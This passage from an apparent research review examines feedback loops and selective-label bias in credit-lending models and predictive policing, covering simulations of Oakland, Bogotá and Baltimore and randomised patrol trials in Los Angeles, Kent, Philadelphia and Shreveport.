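In the theory of performative prediction, retraining can settle at what Perdomo and colleagues call a stable point, a model that looks optimal on the data it produces but is not necessarily the best choice. In the earlier example of two borrower groups, a bank that starts by forecasting a 50 percent default rate for everyone sees 70 percent of the riskier group default. When it raises its forecast for that group to 70 percent, the default rate rises to 74 percent. With further retraining the rate rises to 74.8 percent and settles at 75. Retraining is guaranteed to settle only if the population reacts weakly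 enough to changes in the model.

This theory assumes that the bank sees every outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops that assumption and shows that retraining can fail even if the population does not react. In its example, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have a feature equal to −1, and the rest have +1. The model scores each applicant by multiplying the feature by a number θ, from zero up to some maximum, and the lender accepts scores of zero or above.

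If the lender could see every outcome, the best θ would be zero and everyone would get a loan. But a lender that starts with any positive θ sees outcomes only for the +1 applicants. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum, where it stays. The lender keeps refusing nine applicants in ten, all of whom would have repaid, even though its model fits the data it has as well as possible.

The example is contrived, because the model has no constant term and θ cannot be negative. It proves that retraining on accepted applicants has no general guarantee, but it gives little evidence of how large the error is in practice.

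Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a more ordinary lender. In each of 500 rounds, it scored new applicants, accepted the best, added their outcomes to its data and retrained its model. The model improved as the data grew but remained worse than one trained on everyone's outcomes. Averaged over 100 runs, the share of bad loans among the applicants it would accept was about six percentage points higher. The lender would not have noticed, because the bad-loan rate estimated from its own records was 1.4 percent, while the true rate for new applicants was 21 percent. The gap was widest when the lender accepted few people.

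### Loans that raise or lower later scores

In the ten-loan example, borrowers' creditworthiness does not depend on what the lender does. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a lender whose decisions change applicants' future scores. If ρ(x) is the chance that someone with score *x* repays, the average change in score from a loan is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

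where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ the (negative) change from defaulting. A refused applicant's score does not change.

In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default takes away 150, so a loan raises the score on average if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The lender needs a chance of 80 percent to break even if a default costs four times as much as a repaid loan earns, as in the ten-loan example, and 91 percent if a default costs ten times as much. An applicant with a 75 percent chance of repaying would gain about 19 points on average from a loan, but the lender in the ten-loan example would refuse because it would lose 5 on average.

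Liu and colleagues plot a group's average score change against the share of the group that gets loans, assuming that the lender approves the highest scores first. This "outcome curve" rises at first because the first borrowers are very likely to repay. It peaks when the next borrower's chance of repaying is two-thirds, then falls, and eventually drops below zero. They call a positive average change improvement, zero stagnation and a negative change active harm. If the lender needs a higher repayment rate to profit than borrowers need for their average score to rise, maximising profit never causes active harm, but it can mean approving far fewer loans than would raise the group's average score the most.

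They then tested two fairness rules on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. One required equal approval rates for black and white applicants, and the other required equal rates only among applicants who would repay. When a default cost four times the profit on a repaid loan, the first rule lowered black borrowers' average score because it led the lender to approve many people who were likely to default. The first rule did not lower the average when a default cost ten times the profit, and the second rule did not lower it in either case.

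The figures of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the results depend on them. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) notes that earlier methods needed to know in advance how decisions later affect people, and proposes learning this from historical data instead. Liu and colleagues also assume that the lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying, so it cannot make the mistake in the ten-loan example. They do consider a lender that underestimates a group's scores and therefore lends too little to that group, which makes a fairness rule more likely to help.

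Combining the two models shows what applicants lose when they are wrongly refused. In the group that repays 85 percent of the time, a loan would raise a borrower's score by about 41 points on average. If an unlucky trial leads the lender to stop lending to this group, its members' scores stay the same while similar people elsewhere gain points. Liu and colleagues model only one step ahead, but they expect wrongful refusals to produce a growing gap between groups.

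### When lending could run away

Lending becomes more like the urn model as gaps grow. A credit file is partly a count, because each account adds to the history that a score can use. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) suggest the term "credit score hysteresis" for the way unequal access to credit now produces unequal credit records later. This would become a runaway loop only if refusals kept files thin, thin files made scores noisier, and noisier scores led to more refusals.

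The last link holds only for some groups. A lender that knows a score is noisy gives it less weight and relies more on the average for similar applicants. Suppose the true chance of repaying in one group averages 75 percent, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and the lender requires an estimate of at least 80 percent. Let *w* be the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. The lender's estimate for each applicant is then 75 + w(score − 75), with the score expressed as a repayment percentage. If both true risk and noise follow normal distributions, which Blattner and Nelson also assume, the approval rates are:

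| Share of score variation that is real (*w*) | Approved, group averaging 75% | Approved, group averaging 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31% | 69% |
| 80% | 29% | 71% |
| 40% | 21% | 79% |
| 20% | 13% | 87% |

Noise in the scores lowers approvals in the first group, because few people can show that they are better than average, but raises them in the second, because the average applicant already qualifies. Approvals can therefore spiral downward only in a group whose average is below the cut-off. If refusals kept making the first group's scores noisier, its approvals would fall towards zero, even though 31 percent of its members meet the lender's own standard.

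Several things could stop this cycle: approved borrowers build longer files, refused applicants can use secured cards, and lenders can look at income. Blattner and Nelson find that credit scores are noisier for low-income and minority applicants, but their lending model covers a single decision, so it does not show whether the cycle reinforces itself.

### What rival lenders and credit bureaus can supply

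The models so far have only one lender. In a competitive market, any lender could earn an average of 5 per loan by lending to a group that repays 85 percent of the time. If three lenders each ran their own ten-loan trial and ignored the others' results, the chance that all three would give up is 0.18³, or about 0.6 percent. A lender could also check credit bureau records later to see how the people it refused had handled other debts.

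For US mortgages, repayment of other debts works well as a substitute for the missing outcome. Blattner and Nelson inferred a refusal when a mortgage lender had requested someone's credit file but no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters. They then checked whether the applicant fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying, which they could do for nearly all the refused applicants. Such data make reject inference, estimating how refused applicants would have repaid, much less speculative.

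Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the fact that some decision-makers approve applicants whom others would refuse. If applications are assigned to loan officers at random, lenient officers' loans provide outcomes missing from strict officers' records. They tested the idea on 10,459 home loans by simulating ten loan officers and hiding some of the known outcomes. Because a real lender had approved every loan, the test could not cover people whom all lenders refuse.

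The same limit applies to bureau data. More than 90 percent of the mortgage applicants already had another loan on file, but a first-time borrower whom every lender refuses has none. Blattner and Nelson suggest that disadvantaged borrowers may also make more use of lenders that do not report to the bureaus. Repayment of other debts is an imperfect proxy for repayment of the refused loan. Default on other loans predicted mortgage default well, but Blattner and Nelson could check this only among people who had received mortgages. Refused applicants may find it easier to keep up with a credit card because they have no mortgage payment.

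Sharing records can even spread a mistake. If the second and third lenders in the example see the first one's results and avoid the group after a bad trial, the chance that the whole market abandons the group rises from 0.6 percent back to 18 percent. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) studies a similar problem in hiring. Firms take turns hiring one worker each, and every firm can see how all previous hires performed. None of the firms is prejudiced, and the groups are equally skilled. But early estimates for the minority are less reliable because firms have hired fewer of its members. If those estimates are too low, firms hire from the majority, and the underestimate persists no matter how many firms share the data.

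In Komiyama and Noda's model, this trap does not last when the groups are of equal size. Variety among applicants also helps, because an exceptional minority candidate may win the job despite the underestimate and so provide new data. Lending should be somewhat less prone to the trap, since a loan applicant only has to clear a cut-off, not beat every other candidate. But lenders have the same reason to avoid experimenting as the firms in the model. A lender that makes trial loans bears the losses, while its rivals can also learn from the results.

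## Simulations of predictive policing on city crime data

The urn model of Ensign and colleagues has two districts and one officer. Four other studies simulate whole cities, or grids as detailed as a city map, and most use the formula that PredPol published. To judge a forecast, each study needs a stand-in for actual crime, including crimes the police never heard about. One takes it from a health survey, one from a survey of crime victims, one mainly from a random number generator, and one from police records. The source largely determines which errors each study can detect.

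### Oakland: drug records against a health survey

Lum and Isaac started with a synthetic population, a list of imaginary residents that matches Oakland's demographic make-up. They then used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users live in each grid square. They assumed that national patterns hold in Oakland and that people commit drug offences near where they live.

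PredPol's algorithm forecast drug crime from Oakland's police records. For each day of 2011, it used the previous six months of records, according to Isaac and Lum's slides from October 2016, and flagged the squares with the highest predicted rates for extra patrols. It kept flagging areas that were already over-represented in the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

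This run contained no feedback because each day's new data were the records Oakland's police made in 2011, regardless of which squares the algorithm flagged. The twofold gap therefore shows how a forecast passes on the bias already in its data, and is not evidence of a feedback loop.

Lum and Isaac added the feedback loop in a second run. Whenever the algorithm flagged a square, they increased the number of crimes observed there by 20 percent and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. Predicted crime in the flagged squares, relative to the rest of the city, then rose above its level in the first run.

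The design limits this feedback because the 20 percent is added to the crimes police actually recorded, so it does not compound. If the algorithm flagged the same squares every day and its parameters stayed fixed, their predicted rates would level off about 20 percent higher than without feedback once all six months of records included the extra crimes. The urn model has no such limit. In the Oakland run, a square with no drug records also cannot gain any, since 20 percent of zero is zero, so a patrol there could never reveal crimes missing from the records.

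Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum replied, in answers HRDAG published, that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 percent of the incidents involved possession, not dealing. She added that the second run does not depend on the survey estimates, because it compares the algorithm's forecasts with and without the extra crimes.

### The objection that PredPol did not forecast drug crime

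A more serious complaint was that nobody used the software this way. In *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* (The Appeal, 2018), the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson called the study hypothetical, noting that PredPol left drug crimes and arrests out of its forecasts and that Oakland did not use the software.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) take a similar view in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Mohler co-founded PredPol. The team's own data from the Los Angeles trial showed no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between days with the algorithm's map and days with a human analyst's. They point out that most place-based systems rely on crimes the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, so any feedback loop would send patrols to places where residents call the police. They accept that "pessimism may be warranted" for a system that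 uses arrests or crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

Lum and Isaac responded in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*. They had chosen drug crime because police records of it can be compared with public health surveys, while comparable data for burglary or assault are much harder to find. Forecasting drug crime was also a realistic use of predictive policing. The US National Institute of Justice had offered more than $1.2 million in prizes for forecasting several categories of crime, one of which included drugs, and a team led by Mohler was among the winners. Hamden, Connecticut, had sought bids for a contract to predict gang activity and drug crime. Oakland itself had budgeted $158,400 for PredPol before its police department cancelled the purchase.

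Lum had also explained to HRDAG's readers that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest, so they resembled PredPol's usual inputs more than critics assumed. This only partly answers the critics, because reports of drug possession still come mostly from officers.

These replies justify using drug crime as a test case, but they do not show that forecasts of burglary, which victims do report, would be distorted in the same way. The broader claim that residents' reports are also unrepresentative needed a separate test.

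### Bogotá: forecasts from victims' reports alone

In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used a survey in which Bogotá's chamber of commerce asked roughly 10,000 people whether they had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had reported it. The data contain no arrests or incidents discovered by police. Across the city's 19 urban districts, between 5 and 18 percent of people had been victims, and between 13 and 33 percent of victims had reported the crime to the police.

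Akpinar and colleagues used these rates to generate six years of synthetic crime. They simulated crimes with an aftershock model much like PredPol's, then randomly deleted some until each district had the right number for its population and victimisation rate. They treated the remaining crimes as the true crime, then deleted more so that the police would know about only the share reported in each district.

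They fitted one forecasting model to all the crimes and another to the reported ones, using 1,500 days of data for each. Over the next 189 days, each model's hot spots were the 50 squares with the highest predictions, which covered about 5.7 percent of the city's area. They added each day's new crimes to the data before making the next forecast. They repeated the exercise 50 times.

The model with complete data put about the right number of hot spots in every district. The model with only reported crimes moved them towards districts where victims more often go to the police. Usaquén, which had the highest victimisation rate and the lowest reporting rate, got 20 percent of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy got 126 percent. This is because, based on the survey rates, Kennedy has about 1.6 times as many victims as Usaquén but 3.4 times as many reports.

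The skew also changed how much crime a square needed to become a hot spot. The crime rates below are for a simulated population one-fortieth the size of the real one.

| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | True crimes per day needed for a hot spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
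| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to count as a hot spot. With complete data, the threshold was around 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots.

Akpinar and colleagues tried correcting the forecasts by dividing each square's forecast by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the truth, but the hot spots were often in the wrong squares. In Usaquén, where the reporting rate is 0.13, the correction multiplies every forecast by 7.7, which also magnifies chance differences in which victims report. A better correction would need a separate reporting rate for each of several hundred squares. Even a much larger survey might not provide these rates, because such surveys usually record where victims live, not where the crimes took place.

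A simple moving average of past crime counts produced the same skew, so the aftershock formula did not cause it. The skew also did not consistently hurt poorer districts. Residents of Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, both report a smaller share of crimes than average. American evidence is mixed too. One study that Akpinar and colleagues cite found that police learned of 44 percent of assaults in which both victim and offender were black, against 25 to 33 percent for other combinations. Another found that residents of Milwaukee, especially in black neighbourhoods, reported less crime after news broke of police violence against an unarmed black man.

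The Bogotá simulation has no feedback loop, since patrols affect neither crime nor reporting. The error persists because each day's reports have the same skew as the previous day's. More data of the same kind would not correct it, nor would PredPol's main safeguard, which is to remove incidents that police discover themselves.

A loop could still form if patrols made people more willing to report crime, because the extra reports would bring in more patrols. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of Bolivia, makes reporting depend partly on trust in institutions, so a reform that builds trust can raise recorded crime while actual crime stays the same.

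### Hot spots from random crime

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, started with unbiased data. They scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares, so every square had the same true rate, and fitted PredPol's model to five days of records. In the simulation, police recorded about 30 percent of crimes in every square. Extra recording rose with the predicted crime rate, from none in squares two or more standard deviations below the average to a maximum in squares two or more above it. The researchers re-estimated the model every day.

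Hot spots formed even though the crimes were random. A square that had a few more crimes than usual by chance received a higher score, which led to more recording there and a still higher score. The loop was visible by day 10, and by day 48 the squares had separated into heavily and lightly recorded groups. In a smaller test in which patrols added no records, the algorithm correctly treated the random crimes as background.

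Researchers disagree about what caused this. Chapman and colleagues argue that a model can create a biased loop without biased data, because PredPol's formula assumes that each crime makes others nearby more likely. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They observe that the hot spots disappeared in the test without patrol records, which used the same model on different data, and this counts against blaming the model. They also suspect that a shortage of police contributed. By their account, only the ten top-ranked areas received patrols, so ten areas would have stood out the next day even if the model had scored every area equally.

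Their first point is sound, and Chapman and colleagues also attribute the reinforcement to police dispatch. The second doesn't fit Chapman and colleagues' procedure, in which recording rises gradually with the score. But that procedure works much like a shortage of patrols, because it measures scores in standard deviations. When all the squares have nearly the same score, the standard deviation is tiny, and a square barely above the average can get the maximum extra recording. If recording had depended on the predicted number of crimes instead, squares with similar predictions would have received similar amounts of extra recording.

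Recording rates also determine how strong the loop is. Suppose police record 20 percent of crimes in the lowest-scoring squares and 50 percent in the highest-scoring ones. If two such squares each have ten crimes a day, police record two in the first and five in the second. When Chapman and colleagues raised the minimum recording rate and lowered the maximum, the squares no longer diverged.

One version of the simulation averaged ten crimes a day in every square, far more than a real patrol box would see. Chapman and colleagues also tried realistic volumes, based on police data for Hackney, a London borough that they mistakenly place in Kent. At these volumes, the feedback loop was weaker, but recorded crime had little relation to true crime, and they call the results inconclusive about feedback.

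### Baltimore: predictive software against ordinary hot-spot policing

A city that gives up predictive software will usually still use crime records to decide where to patrol. The older method, hot-spot policing, sends officers to places with a high density of recent crime. Semsar and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation of Baltimore, where police began to use predictive software around 2018.

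They compared PredPol's 2015 formula with two hot-spot maps. They made each map with kernel density estimation, which places a small hill at the location of every recorded crime and adds the hills together. One map used a month of records, which is closer to normal practice, and the other used about a year, to match the data PredPol received.

Semsar and colleagues used the crimes in Baltimore's police database as the true crimes. The simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. On the first day, PredPol and the one-year map had every recorded crime since the start of 2018, while the one-month map had only the previous month's. After that, a crime entered the data only if a simulated officer detected it or a resident reported it. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime there, two together had a 75 percent chance and three had an 88 percent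 chance. The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the chance of a report (zero or 40 percent) and the crimes covered (all types or aggravated assault only). They ran each of the eight combinations 20 times.

PredPol did well on average. It detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. In six settings, it had the smallest gap between black and white neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. It also spread officers most evenly over individual neighbourhoods in six settings, while the one-month map spread them least evenly in all eight.

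The trends looked worse for PredPol. The table counts the settings in which each kind of inequality grew over the 300 days.

| What grew more unequal | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police presence across neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Police relative to crime, black and white neighbourhoods | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Average police share, black and white neighbourhoods | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

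Inequality also grew fastest under PredPol on most of the measures. On the first day, PredPol detected the most crime in half the settings, but by the last day the one-year map was ahead in six of the eight. Semsar and colleagues infer that PredPol might do worse than hot-spot policing over a longer period, though they did not simulate one.

The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the simulation used. PredPol's patrols shifted towards black neighbourhoods when it used aggravated assaults, but towards white ones in most settings when it used all crime types. In the latter case, the areas that most often got more than their share of police included Mount Vernon and Canton. This differs from the Oakland result, but the two studies measure different things. Black neighbourhoods in Baltimore still received more police on average in most of the simulations. Because the simulation treats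 police records as complete and accurate, it cannot detect the kind of bias Lum and Isaac found in Oakland's records.

The racial gap did not widen steadily, and in some settings it narrowed. It narrowed only when patrols were shifting towards the group that started with fewer police. For example, if black neighbourhoods begin with more police but the loop shifts patrols towards white ones, the gap closes and then reopens in the other direction. A simulation that stops before the gap reopens would show an improvement. When crime moves to a new area, residents' reports can also draw patrols there, temporarily interrupting the loop.

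Some of these findings follow partly from the assumptions. Semsar and colleagues report that settings with more even patrols also had higher detection, but the detection formula gives higher totals to any method that spreads officers out. If two neighbourhoods have equal crime, placing one officer in each detects half of the total, while placing both in the same one detects only 37.5 percent.

The trends are also hard to attribute to feedback. The 300 days run from January to late October, and crime patterns change with the seasons. None of the eight settings is a comparison run in which every crime is recorded regardless of where officers are. Lum and Isaac had such a run, as did Chapman and colleagues. Without one, it is unclear how much of the growing inequality came from the feedback loop and how much from changes in the crime itself. The comparison between methods is more reliable because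 all three were tested on the same crimes, although the eight settings share one city's data and so are not eight independent tests.

### How much crime a patrol discovers

Simulations can show that a feedback loop is possible and what conditions it requires. With PredPol's formula, patrols that add crime records raise the scores of the places they visit, even if those places began with no more crime than anywhere else. The loop weakens when police learn of most crimes without a patrol and disappears when patrols add no records. It also requires a rule that turns small differences in score into large differences in police attention.

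No simulation can establish that this happened in a real city. The Markup (2021) noted that the Oakland study "did not involve actual predictions", meaning forecasts PredPol had made for a police force. Real officers may ignore the map or visit the predicted areas for only a few minutes. They may also deter crime, which none of the four simulations accounts for.

The results depend most on how many extra crimes a patrol records, and nobody had measured that. Lum and Isaac assumed that a patrol increases recorded crime by 20 percent. Semsar and colleagues assumed that a single officer in a neighbourhood detects half of its crime, which is hard to believe for burglary. Even a modest increase could matter. Semsar and colleagues report that in an earlier simulation by Brantingham, adding 10 percent to the crime counts noticeably shifted the model's estimates.

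The true figure may be much lower for some patrols. Akpinar and colleagues cite a field experiment in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hot-spot patrols produced four arrests. Officers can record a crime without arresting anyone, so this does not rule out a loop, but four arrests is far fewer than we would expect if one officer detected half the crime in a neighbourhood. A better estimate would require comparing the records of places that police patrolled with those of similar places that they did not.

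## Randomised trials of predictive patrols

Police send patrols to places that already have many crime records, so researchers can learn little about the patrols' effects by comparing patrolled places with unpatrolled ones. Randomly assigning patrols removes that problem, and police forces in Los Angeles, Kent, Philadelphia and Shreveport let researchers do this. The trials tested whether forecasts were accurate and whether patrols reduced crime. None was designed to test for a feedback loop, although some of the results are relevant to that question.

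### Los Angeles and Kent: the algorithm against crime analysts

Mohler and colleagues compared PredPol's algorithm with police crime analysts. In three Los Angeles divisions, an analyst and the algorithm each chose 20 boxes for the coming shift, and officers were randomly assigned one of the two maps for the next 24 hours. The maps looked identical, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Between November 2011 and January 2013, the trial covered 124 days in Foothill, 152 in North Hollywood and 234 in Southwest.

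The Kent trial tested only accuracy. On 58 days in early 2013, an analyst and the algorithm placed boxes in the Maidstone and Sevenoaks divisions, but officers never received them. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day studying known offenders and the places they often went, while the Los Angeles analysts mostly put their boxes on clusters of recent crimes.

The table shows the share of recorded crimes that fell inside the boxes when officers did not have the map in question.

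| Division | Algorithm | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 9.8% (60 of 615) | 6.8% (42 of 615) |
| Sevenoaks | 6.8% (39 of 576) | 4.0% (23 of 576) |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% (46 of 986) | 2.1% (20 of 933) |

The algorithm did better in all three divisions, and chance is an unlikely explanation, especially in Southwest. (The paper gives two p-values for Southwest, 0.0012 and 0.0184. The counts support the smaller one.) But in Southwest, a map that ranked squares by their crimes over the previous seven days would also have beaten the analyst, predicting 27 of the 933 crimes to the analyst's 20. The algorithm used a year of records, and Mohler and colleagues compared it only with three-day and seven-day maps, so its advantage may come partly from the longer record and not from the aftershock formula.

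All seven of the paper's authors had a stake in the result. Five held stock in PredPol, which Mohler and Brantingham co-founded, and the other two worked for the police forces that hosted the trials.

### Did the algorithm's map reduce crime?

The trial's best-known finding is that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4 percent. Mohler and colleagues reached this figure by estimating, separately for algorithm days and analyst days, how crime across the division varied with the minutes officers spent in the boxes. They did not get it by comparing the two kinds of day. On algorithm days, 1,000 more minutes of patrol were associated with 0.98 fewer crimes, with a standard error of 0.43. At the average of 31 minutes per box per day, that means 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58. The standard error implies a range of roughly 1 to 14 percent for the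 reduction.

On analyst days, the estimate was 0.47 fewer crimes, with a standard error of 0.51. The gap between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error, so the trial does not show that the algorithm's map prevented more crime than the analyst's. Brantingham and colleagues later acknowledged this, but CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, describes the difference as statistically significant.

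Another weakness of the 7.4 percent figure is that the trial randomised which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had time to spare, and they would have had less of it on days with many burglaries. High crime would therefore coincide with little patrolling even if patrols prevented no crime.

Comparing the days directly avoids this problem. The published counts give these averages for burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles:

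| Division | Crimes per day, algorithm's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Overall, crime was about 1 percent lower on algorithm days, with a margin of error of at least six percentage points. This direct comparison is consistent with the algorithm having no advantage, and also with the advantage of about four points implied by the estimates based on patrol time.

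### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

Brantingham and colleagues later examined arrests from the same days. Across each division as a whole, the racial and ethnic mix of people arrested was almost the same under both maps. Black people accounted for 10.8 percent of arrests on algorithm days and 11.5 percent on analyst days in Foothill, 14.9 percent on both in North Hollywood, and 67.3 and 66.4 percent respectively in Southwest. A test covering all three divisions showed no significant difference (p = 0.70).

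The number of arrests changed little across the divisions but roughly doubled inside the boxes. The counts cover black, Latino and white people. North Hollywood had more analyst days than algorithm days, so its counts for algorithm days are scaled up to match.

| Division | All arrests: algorithm days | All arrests: analyst days | Arrests in the algorithm's boxes | Arrests in the analyst's boxes |
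|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,092 | 1,016 | 61 | 33 |
| North Hollywood | 1,531 | 1,614 | 57 | 34 |
| Southwest | 2,702 | 2,840 | 208 | 102 |

None of the differences in division totals was significant at the 5 percent level, though the fall in Southwest came close. All three increases inside the boxes were significant. The racial mix of arrests inside the boxes did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), but the numbers are too small to rule out a substantial change. In Southwest, the black share of arrests was 76 percent in the algorithm's boxes and 70 percent in the analyst's, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of four points to a rise of 17. The number of black people arrested can also rise without a change in the mix. Over the three divisions, officers arrested 182 black people in the algorithm's boxes and 82 in the analyst's.

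Brantingham and colleagues suggest that arrests were higher because the algorithm chose places with more crime. They find that arrests per reported crime were about the same in both sets of boxes in North Hollywood and Southwest, and lower in the algorithm's boxes in Foothill. However, the crime counts used to calculate those rates seem too high. In Southwest, the boxes covered about 1 percent of the division, yet the count for the algorithm's boxes is 1,937 crimes. At the city's average rate, a whole division would record only about 2,700 crimes in 117 days. The count probably includes crimes from times when the boxes were not active, so the rates of arrests per crime deserve little weight.

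A better way to test whether patrols themselves produced the extra arrests would be to compare arrests inside the algorithm's boxes on days when officers received its map and days when they received the analyst's. The algorithm drew boxes in Southwest every day, so this comparison would hold the choice of place constant and change only the patrol. The published comparison of this kind covers only burglary and vehicle crime. Doing the same for drug possession or other offences that officers discover would measure the first step of a feedback loop, which simulations have had to assume.

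The arrest data also leave out stops and searches that did not end in an arrest. They come from a comparison of two ways of directing the same police force, so they cannot show whether its arrests were biased to begin with, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge.

### Philadelphia: which kind of patrol works

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of using crime forecasts with usual policing. The forecasting software, HunchLab, combined crime records with information such as household income, housing density and distance to schools. It selected three 500-foot squares in each district for an eight-hour shift. The researchers randomly assigned 20 districts to four groups of five. In the first group, officers were told about the squares at roll call. In the second, a marked car patrolled the squares, and in the third,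 an unmarked car did. The fourth group had no access to the forecasts and policed as usual.

The trial had a three-month phase for property crime in summer 2015 and another for violent crime the following winter, with a new random assignment in between. Officers could not stay inside squares the size of a city block, so the researchers also counted crimes in the adjoining squares.

Property crime was 31 percent lower in the districts with marked cars than in the control districts. But the 95 percent interval is wide, from 73 percent lower to 78 percent higher, because there were few crimes to count. The target areas in the five control districts had only 68 property crimes over the whole phase. On his project page, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, Ratcliffe puts the estimated reduction at about three crimes per district in three months. Unmarked cars and roll-call briefings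 showed no benefit.

In the violent crime phase, the control districts' target areas had only 24 crimes. Compared with the control districts, estimated violent crime was 56 percent higher where officers were only told about the squares, 24 percent higher with marked cars and 4 percent higher with unmarked cars. Ratcliffe and colleagues report none of these differences as statistically significant. CrimeSolutions describes the first two as significant, along with the fall in property crime under marked cars, and rates the programme overall as "Ineffective". There are too few data to support either that rating or a favourable one.

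### Shreveport: forecasts against ordinary hot-spot maps

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model to estimate the chance of a property crime in each 400-foot square over the next month. Its inputs included past crimes, calls about disorder and juvenile arrests. From June to December 2012, three randomly chosen districts used the forecasts, while three similar districts aimed their operations at recent clusters of crime. Both groups could pay officers overtime for this work. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood evaluated the trial for RAND, a research institute, in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014).

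Property crimes fell by about 40 per district in the forecast group and 24 in the other group, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54. RAND calculated that a trial this small could detect only a fall in crime of about 30 percent or more.

The forecast districts also used their extra patrols differently. Two of them shared a commander and concentrated on people with serious criminal records, while the third focused on drugs and truancy. In the first four months, crime in the two districts fell by 35 percent relative to their controls, a statistically significant drop. But RAND found this only by analysing subsets of the data after it had the main result, and the gap between the two groups of districts had been as large several times in the previous five years. Officer hours on the project fell from 1,149 in June to 351 in December.

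### Why a null result does not rule out a loop

In Los Angeles, the algorithm and the analysts used the same police records. Suppose patrols on an algorithm day add ten records to one neighbourhood. Those records are in the database the next morning, whichever map the draw selects. If the analyst follows recorded crime, the analyst's boxes move towards that neighbourhood too. Patrols there can then keep increasing under both maps while the difference between the maps stays small. Running the trial for ten years would not solve this, because the two arms would still share their data every day.

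Comparing the algorithm with analysts can also hide a bias that both share. If past records exaggerate crime in black neighbourhoods, an analyst who puts boxes on the map where crimes were recently recorded will reproduce the exaggeration. Similar arrest patterns would then mean that both methods had the same bias.

The trial was also short compared with the one-year window of records that the algorithm used. By the end, test days on which officers had followed the algorithm made up 17 percent of that window in Foothill, 19 percent in North Hollywood and 32 percent in Southwest. Records from those patrols therefore had little time to affect the forecasts.

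A feedback loop was more likely to form around the algorithm's boxes than the analysts', because the algorithm kept choosing the same places. In Southwest, 97 percent of its boxes reappeared the next day and 62 percent were still there after 30 days. For the analyst's boxes, the figures were 27 and 3 percent. But the forecasts used burglary and vehicle crime, which victims usually report, so even a long trial might have found little feedback.

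The trial found no difference in the racial mix of arrests, which is evidence against the claim that switching from these analysts to the algorithm immediately made arrests across a division more racially skewed. The algorithm was no worse than the analysts on this measure over six to eight months, but either could still have been part of a feedback loop.

The Philadelphia and Shreveport trials assigned whole districts to each group, so patrols in one group did not create records for the other group's districts. A feedback loop could therefore develop, but the trials left little time for it. Philadelphia's assignments lasted only three months. Its software also varied the chosen squares slightly at random, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring. This variation would also weaken any feedback loop.

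Feedback could occur more directly in Shreveport. From the third month, its daily maps showed where officers had recently stopped people for questioning and where the project's patrols had been. In two of the districts, the people choosing each day's targets used this information partly to avoid places officers had just visited, which would work against a feedback loop. RAND reports that the predicted hot spots barely changed from month to month, which is consistent with lock-in but also with crime staying in the same places.

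### A trial that could detect a loop

To isolate feedback, a trial should compare two versions of the same forecasting system. In half the districts, the system would learn from every record, while in the other half it would ignore offences that its own patrols discovered. Both groups would have the same patrol hours and instructions, and each district's forecasts would use only that district's records. The trial should include offences that officers discover, such as drug possession, because otherwise the two versions would have nearly the same data.

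Trials should randomise districts rather than days, and each district should keep its assignment for years. If the system uses a one-year window of records, some records from before the trial will remain in its data until the end of the first year. Any drift after that would take at least another year or two to become visible.

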